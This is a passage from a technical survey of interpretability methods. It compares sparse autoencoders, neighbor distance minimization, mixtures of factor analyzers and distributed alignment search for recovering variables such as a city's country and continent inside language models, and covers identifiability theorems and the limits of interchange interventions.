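$$F_\zeta(x)=F(x)+\zeta\cdot(x-x_1),$$

where $x_1$ is one of the observed activations, agrees with $F$ on all the observed data. But an edit $v$ changes the two responses by amounts that differ by $\zeta\cdot v$. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed span, though each group had at most 11 prompts, which can span no more than ten dimensions.

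This is less of an obstacle in interpretability than in ordinary data analysis, because researchers have the model and can, for example, feed it an activation for a European city in Japan and see what it outputs. End-to-end training runs the model only on reconstructions of real activations, and it has no target for activations that never occur. DAS gets its targets from a hand-written causal model.

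### Data alone cannot identify independent factors

Machine learning researchers studied a more general version of this problem, called disentanglement, before SAEs became popular. A representation is disentangled if each of its coordinates varies with just one of the factors that produced the data. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that no unsupervised method can guarantee a disentangled representation for arbitrary data.

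Suppose the data depend on two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, each with a standard normal distribution. Now define

$$\hat z_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad \hat z_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

These are also independent and standard normal, and they can describe exactly the same data. But changing $z_1$ alone changes both $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$. A method that uses only the data can't identify the true pair, even with infinitely many examples. The theorem shows that for any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density, there are infinitely many alternatives in which every coordinate depends on every true factor.

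A city's country and continent are not independent, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), says in a footnote that a similar result probably holds for dependent factors. The theorem also rules out only a guarantee that holds for arbitrary data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that favours the right solution, and concludes that a method needs either some supervision or suitable built-in assumptions.

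Sparsity is one such assumption. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are each nonzero 10% of the time, independently of each other, the average number nonzero at once is 0.20. At least one factor is nonzero 19% of the time, and both rotated coordinates are then nearly always nonzero, so their average is 0.38. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the true factors, which is why sparse dictionaries can have guarantees that general representations lack.

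### Conditions for recovering a sparse dictionary

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two separately trained SAEs learn nearly the same latents, and activate them nearly the same way, if they meet four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Does it hold for language models? |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | Nearly exact reconstruction on almost every input | Not yet: their SAEs for Pythia-160M have errors of 15 to 18% |
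| Approximate isometry | Latents active on any two inputs point in nearly perpendicular directions | Only partly, though training can improve it |
| Richness | For every latent, two inputs can have that latent and no other in common | Not for separate country and continent latents |
| Diversity | Activation values vary freely within each set of active latents | Unknown |

The richness condition matters most here. Two French cities activate both the France latent and the Europe latent, so no two inputs share only the France latent. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a dictionary with perfect country and continent latents. The dictionary with one latent per city does meet the condition, because two mentions of Paris share only the Paris latent.

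The isometry condition, however, counts against that dictionary. Suppose each city's activation is the sum of four perpendicular directions of equal length, for its identity, country, continent and language. Paris and Lyon share three of these, so their latents have a cosine similarity of 0.75. Nelson and colleagues turn the condition into a training penalty, which for two latents equals the squared cosine, or 0.56 for this pair. Separate latents for the four attributes would have no penalty. In this example, an unsupervised loss would favour the separation that RAVEL rewards, provided the model stores the attributes in perpendicular directions.

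The evidence that this works in practice is weak. On Pythia-160M, the penalty raised SCR from 0.330 to 0.348 and TPP from 0.031 to 0.043, but an ordinary top-k SAE scored 0.381 and 0.043. Chanin's audit also found both metrics unreliable. The penalty seems worth testing on RAVEL.

Nelson and colleagues also measured the overlap between two runs, meaning the share of latents active in either run that were active in both. On synthetic data, ordinary top-k SAEs had an overlap of 0.113. Their best version, which allows negative activation values and refines them over several steps, reached 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the same version reconstructed the activations best but had an overlap of 0.375, below the ordinary SAE's 0.398. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the right solution. Even perfect overlap would not guarantee that the latents were correct, since two runs could both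 learn one latent per city.

Other guarantees rely on assumptions that fit cities no better. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves full recovery when features are so sparse that two are almost never active at once, but a city always has several attributes. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows several features per input, up to a limit, and identifies the smallest set that accounts for the data. For countries and continents, that set seems to be the merged one.

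### What paired examples add

Pairs of examples can resolve the ambiguity if only a few factors change between them. In the example with two normal variables, suppose $z_1$ changes by 1 and $z_2$ stays the same. The true representation changes in one coordinate, while the rotated one changes by 0.71 in both. Across many such pairs, an objective that favors sparse changes picks out the true coordinates. The difference-trained dictionaries of Joshi and colleagues rely on the same idea.

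Cities supply only half of the pairs one would want, because almost no pair differs in continent but not in country. Suppose a city's activation is the sum of a country vector and a continent vector. One can add any vector $w$ to the Europe vector and subtract it from the vector for every European country:

$$(a_{France}-w)+(b_{Europe}+w)=a_{France}+b_{Europe}.$$

Both splits give the same real activations and the same differences between real cities, so no amount of text or pairing can determine which split is correct without a further assumption, such as perpendicular directions. An interchange intervention can distinguish them because replacing France's vector with Japan's gives different activations under the two splits, and one can check which activation still makes the model answer "Europe".

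### Partitioning the space without labels

Huang and Hahn's method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), looks for subspaces rather than single directions. It assumes that a variable takes one value at a time, so the previous word can't be both "John" and "Mary". Within the right subspace, activations should therefore cluster around a limited number of values. A subspace that mixes parts of two variables contains many more combinations of values, so its activations are more spread out.

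NDM rotates the activation space and splits the rotated coordinates into groups. For each activation, it finds the nearest other activation within each group, and it trains the rotation to make these distances small. It also merges any two groups that share too much information. The loss uses no labels or model outputs.

Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on five variables from known circuits in GPT-2 small, such as which name came first. They swapped one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace has nearly all of it. They averaged the coefficient for the raw effects with versions that account for each subspace's size and variance. NDM scored 0.71, subspaces built from clusters of SAE latents 0.56, principal components 0.38 and a random rotation 0.21.

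On the "greater-than" task, for example, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a correct answer by about 30 percentage points, while none of the other 12 swaps lowered it by more than 6 points. But Huang and Hahn used these same tests to choose the best of 24 settings, and the others scored as low as 0.52. They tuned the SAE clusters in a similar way. On two of the five variables, the SAE clusters concentrated the raw effect better than NDM did.

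A concentrated effect also doesn't show that the subspace contains nothing else. A test on Qwen2.5-1.5B comes closer to showing this. The model reads a false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and can either copy that claim or recall that the prize was in Physics. Swapping one subspace disrupted only the recall, and swapping another mainly disrupted the copying.

Huang and Hahn did not compare NDM with DAS. They also chose not to test NDM on RAVEL's attributes, because country and continent share so much information that NDM might merge them even if the model stored them separately. NDM is therefore promising for nearly independent variables, but not for correlated ones like RAVEL's, which are the main basis for comparison with DAS.

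### Regions instead of directions

The best result for an unsupervised method comes from Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*. They model activations as a collection of regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation around it:

$$x\approx \mu_k+W_k z .$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of region $k$, the columns of $W_k$ are its directions, and $z$ gives the position within the region. The technique, a mixture of factor analyzers, dates from the 1990s. Training maximises the probability of the observed activations under the model.

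Shafran and colleagues tested it on MIB, using a supervised mask to choose which centres and directions to swap. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the gap closed is measured on a scale from masked neurons (0%) to DAS (100%).

| Variable | Model | Neuron mask | SAE mask | Regions | DAS | Gap closed by regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | Gemma-2 | 69.7 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 110% |
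| Continent | Llama-3.1 | 78.1 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 117% |
| Language | Gemma-2 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 | 51% |
| Language | Llama-3.1 | 63.1 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 70% |
| Country | Gemma-2 | 65.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 | −185% |
| Country | Llama-3.1 | 60.4 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 | 65% |
| Answer position | Gemma-2 | 82.1 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 | −19% |
| Answer position | Llama-3.1 | 75.0 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 | −27% |

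Regions beat SAEs in every row and match DAS on continent. Their lead over DAS on Llama is only half a point and would disappear against the best-layer score of 83 that Mueller and colleagues report. On answer position, regions close none of the gap.

The comparison also favours regions because Shafran and colleagues trained them on RAVEL's training prompts but used public SAEs trained on general text. Training on task data made SAEs much better for making edits in the name-tracking task, so an SAE trained on the same RAVEL prompts would be a fairer baseline.

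Swapping only the centres gave almost the same RAVEL scores on Gemma-2 (86 for continent, 64 for language and 59 for country), but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. One possible explanation is that cities on the same continent lie near each other, so a region's centre carries the continent and the offset carries more specific facts. If so, the result depends on how the model happens to arrange cities, and the objective does not guarantee it. A mixture with one region per city could fit the data well, and it would have the same problem as a dictionary with one latent per city.

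### Telling which latents to use

Even a perfect unsupervised dictionary has unlabeled latents. Shafran and colleagues still needed counterfactual answers to train their mask, and SAEs on the same benchmark need them too. Guo and colleagues' result implies that statistics about when latents are active can't generally replace those answers, though gradients can predict many effects.

The amount of supervision needed depends on the number of candidates. NDM divided GPT-2 small's activation space into 11 to 13 subspaces at the layers tested, few enough to swap each one in turn and see what changes. A mask over tens of thousands of SAE latents has far more ways to fit accidental patterns in its training pairs. An unsupervised method that found a few complete variables would therefore have an advantage over an SAE, even if both contained the right directions.

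### Subspaces that the model does not use

DAS is an imperfect standard because it can identify features that the model doesn't use, as in the earlier example of a swap along the diagonal between two coordinates. Makelov and colleagues describe this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). In their account, the direction that affects the answer is dormant, meaning it hardly varies on normal inputs. The illusion can also occur in subspaces with more than one dimension.

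One way to check for it is to remove the part of the subspace that later layers ignore. In this example, that leaves only the dormant direction, and swapping it does nothing because the base and source inputs have the same value along it. If the model used the subspace, the effect would remain.

Huang and Hahn give three reasons why the illusion shouldn't seriously affect NDM. They swap activations in the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues recommend as a safer site, and they inspect what the subspaces represent. Their main argument is that NDM looks for subspaces that are independent, not ones that have large effects. If normal activations have the form $(a,0)$, their coordinates along the two diagonals, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, are both $a/\sqrt2$. Each coordinate determines the other, so NDM would avoid this partition.

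DAS doesn't have this protection, because its loss rewards any direction that produces the required answer. Working in the residual stream doesn't fully protect against this either. In GPT-2 small, Braun and colleagues found that the direction with the most variance before layer 10 had very little effect on the output. This doesn't show that DAS exploits such directions on RAVEL, but a test like the one above could help determine whether it does.

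### Maps that can fit anything

The problem is much worse for nonlinear searches. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can align any neural network with any algorithm for the same task. Two of these assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations, and that for each required output, every layer has some activation that produces it.

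If every input produces a different activation, a powerful enough map can recover the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can then output an activation that makes the network give the required answer, even if the network never computes those variables.

Sutter and colleagues found maps with 100% interchange accuracy on the name-tracking task in randomly initialised language models. They also aligned the task with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task. But as training progressed, simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy, so the complexity of the map carries some information about the model.

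Restricting the map to be linear, as DAS does, avoids this general result. DAS can also clearly fail, which a method that could fit anything would not. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS to look for the carry in four-digit addition. The learned subspaces took up more than half of the model's dimensions, yet on 64 held-out pairs the swap produced the intended answer only 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another.

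Researchers can also require a subspace to pass tests it was not trained on. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) responds to Sutter and colleagues by comparing its DAS subspaces with random ones and counting only the improvement over simpler swaps. It also tests whether a subspace learned on one type of problem works on another, and whether separate subspaces control two different ways of using the same information. A subspace that only fitted its training pairs would not be expected to pass these tests.

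The same tests would make the comparison with unsupervised dictionaries fairer. Suppose DAS scores 70 on held-out cities and a dictionary scores 62, but both score 60 on a new form of the question. Much of DAS's lead on the held-out cities would then come from fitting one form of question, and a dictionary could represent the variable that the model uses without matching that lead.
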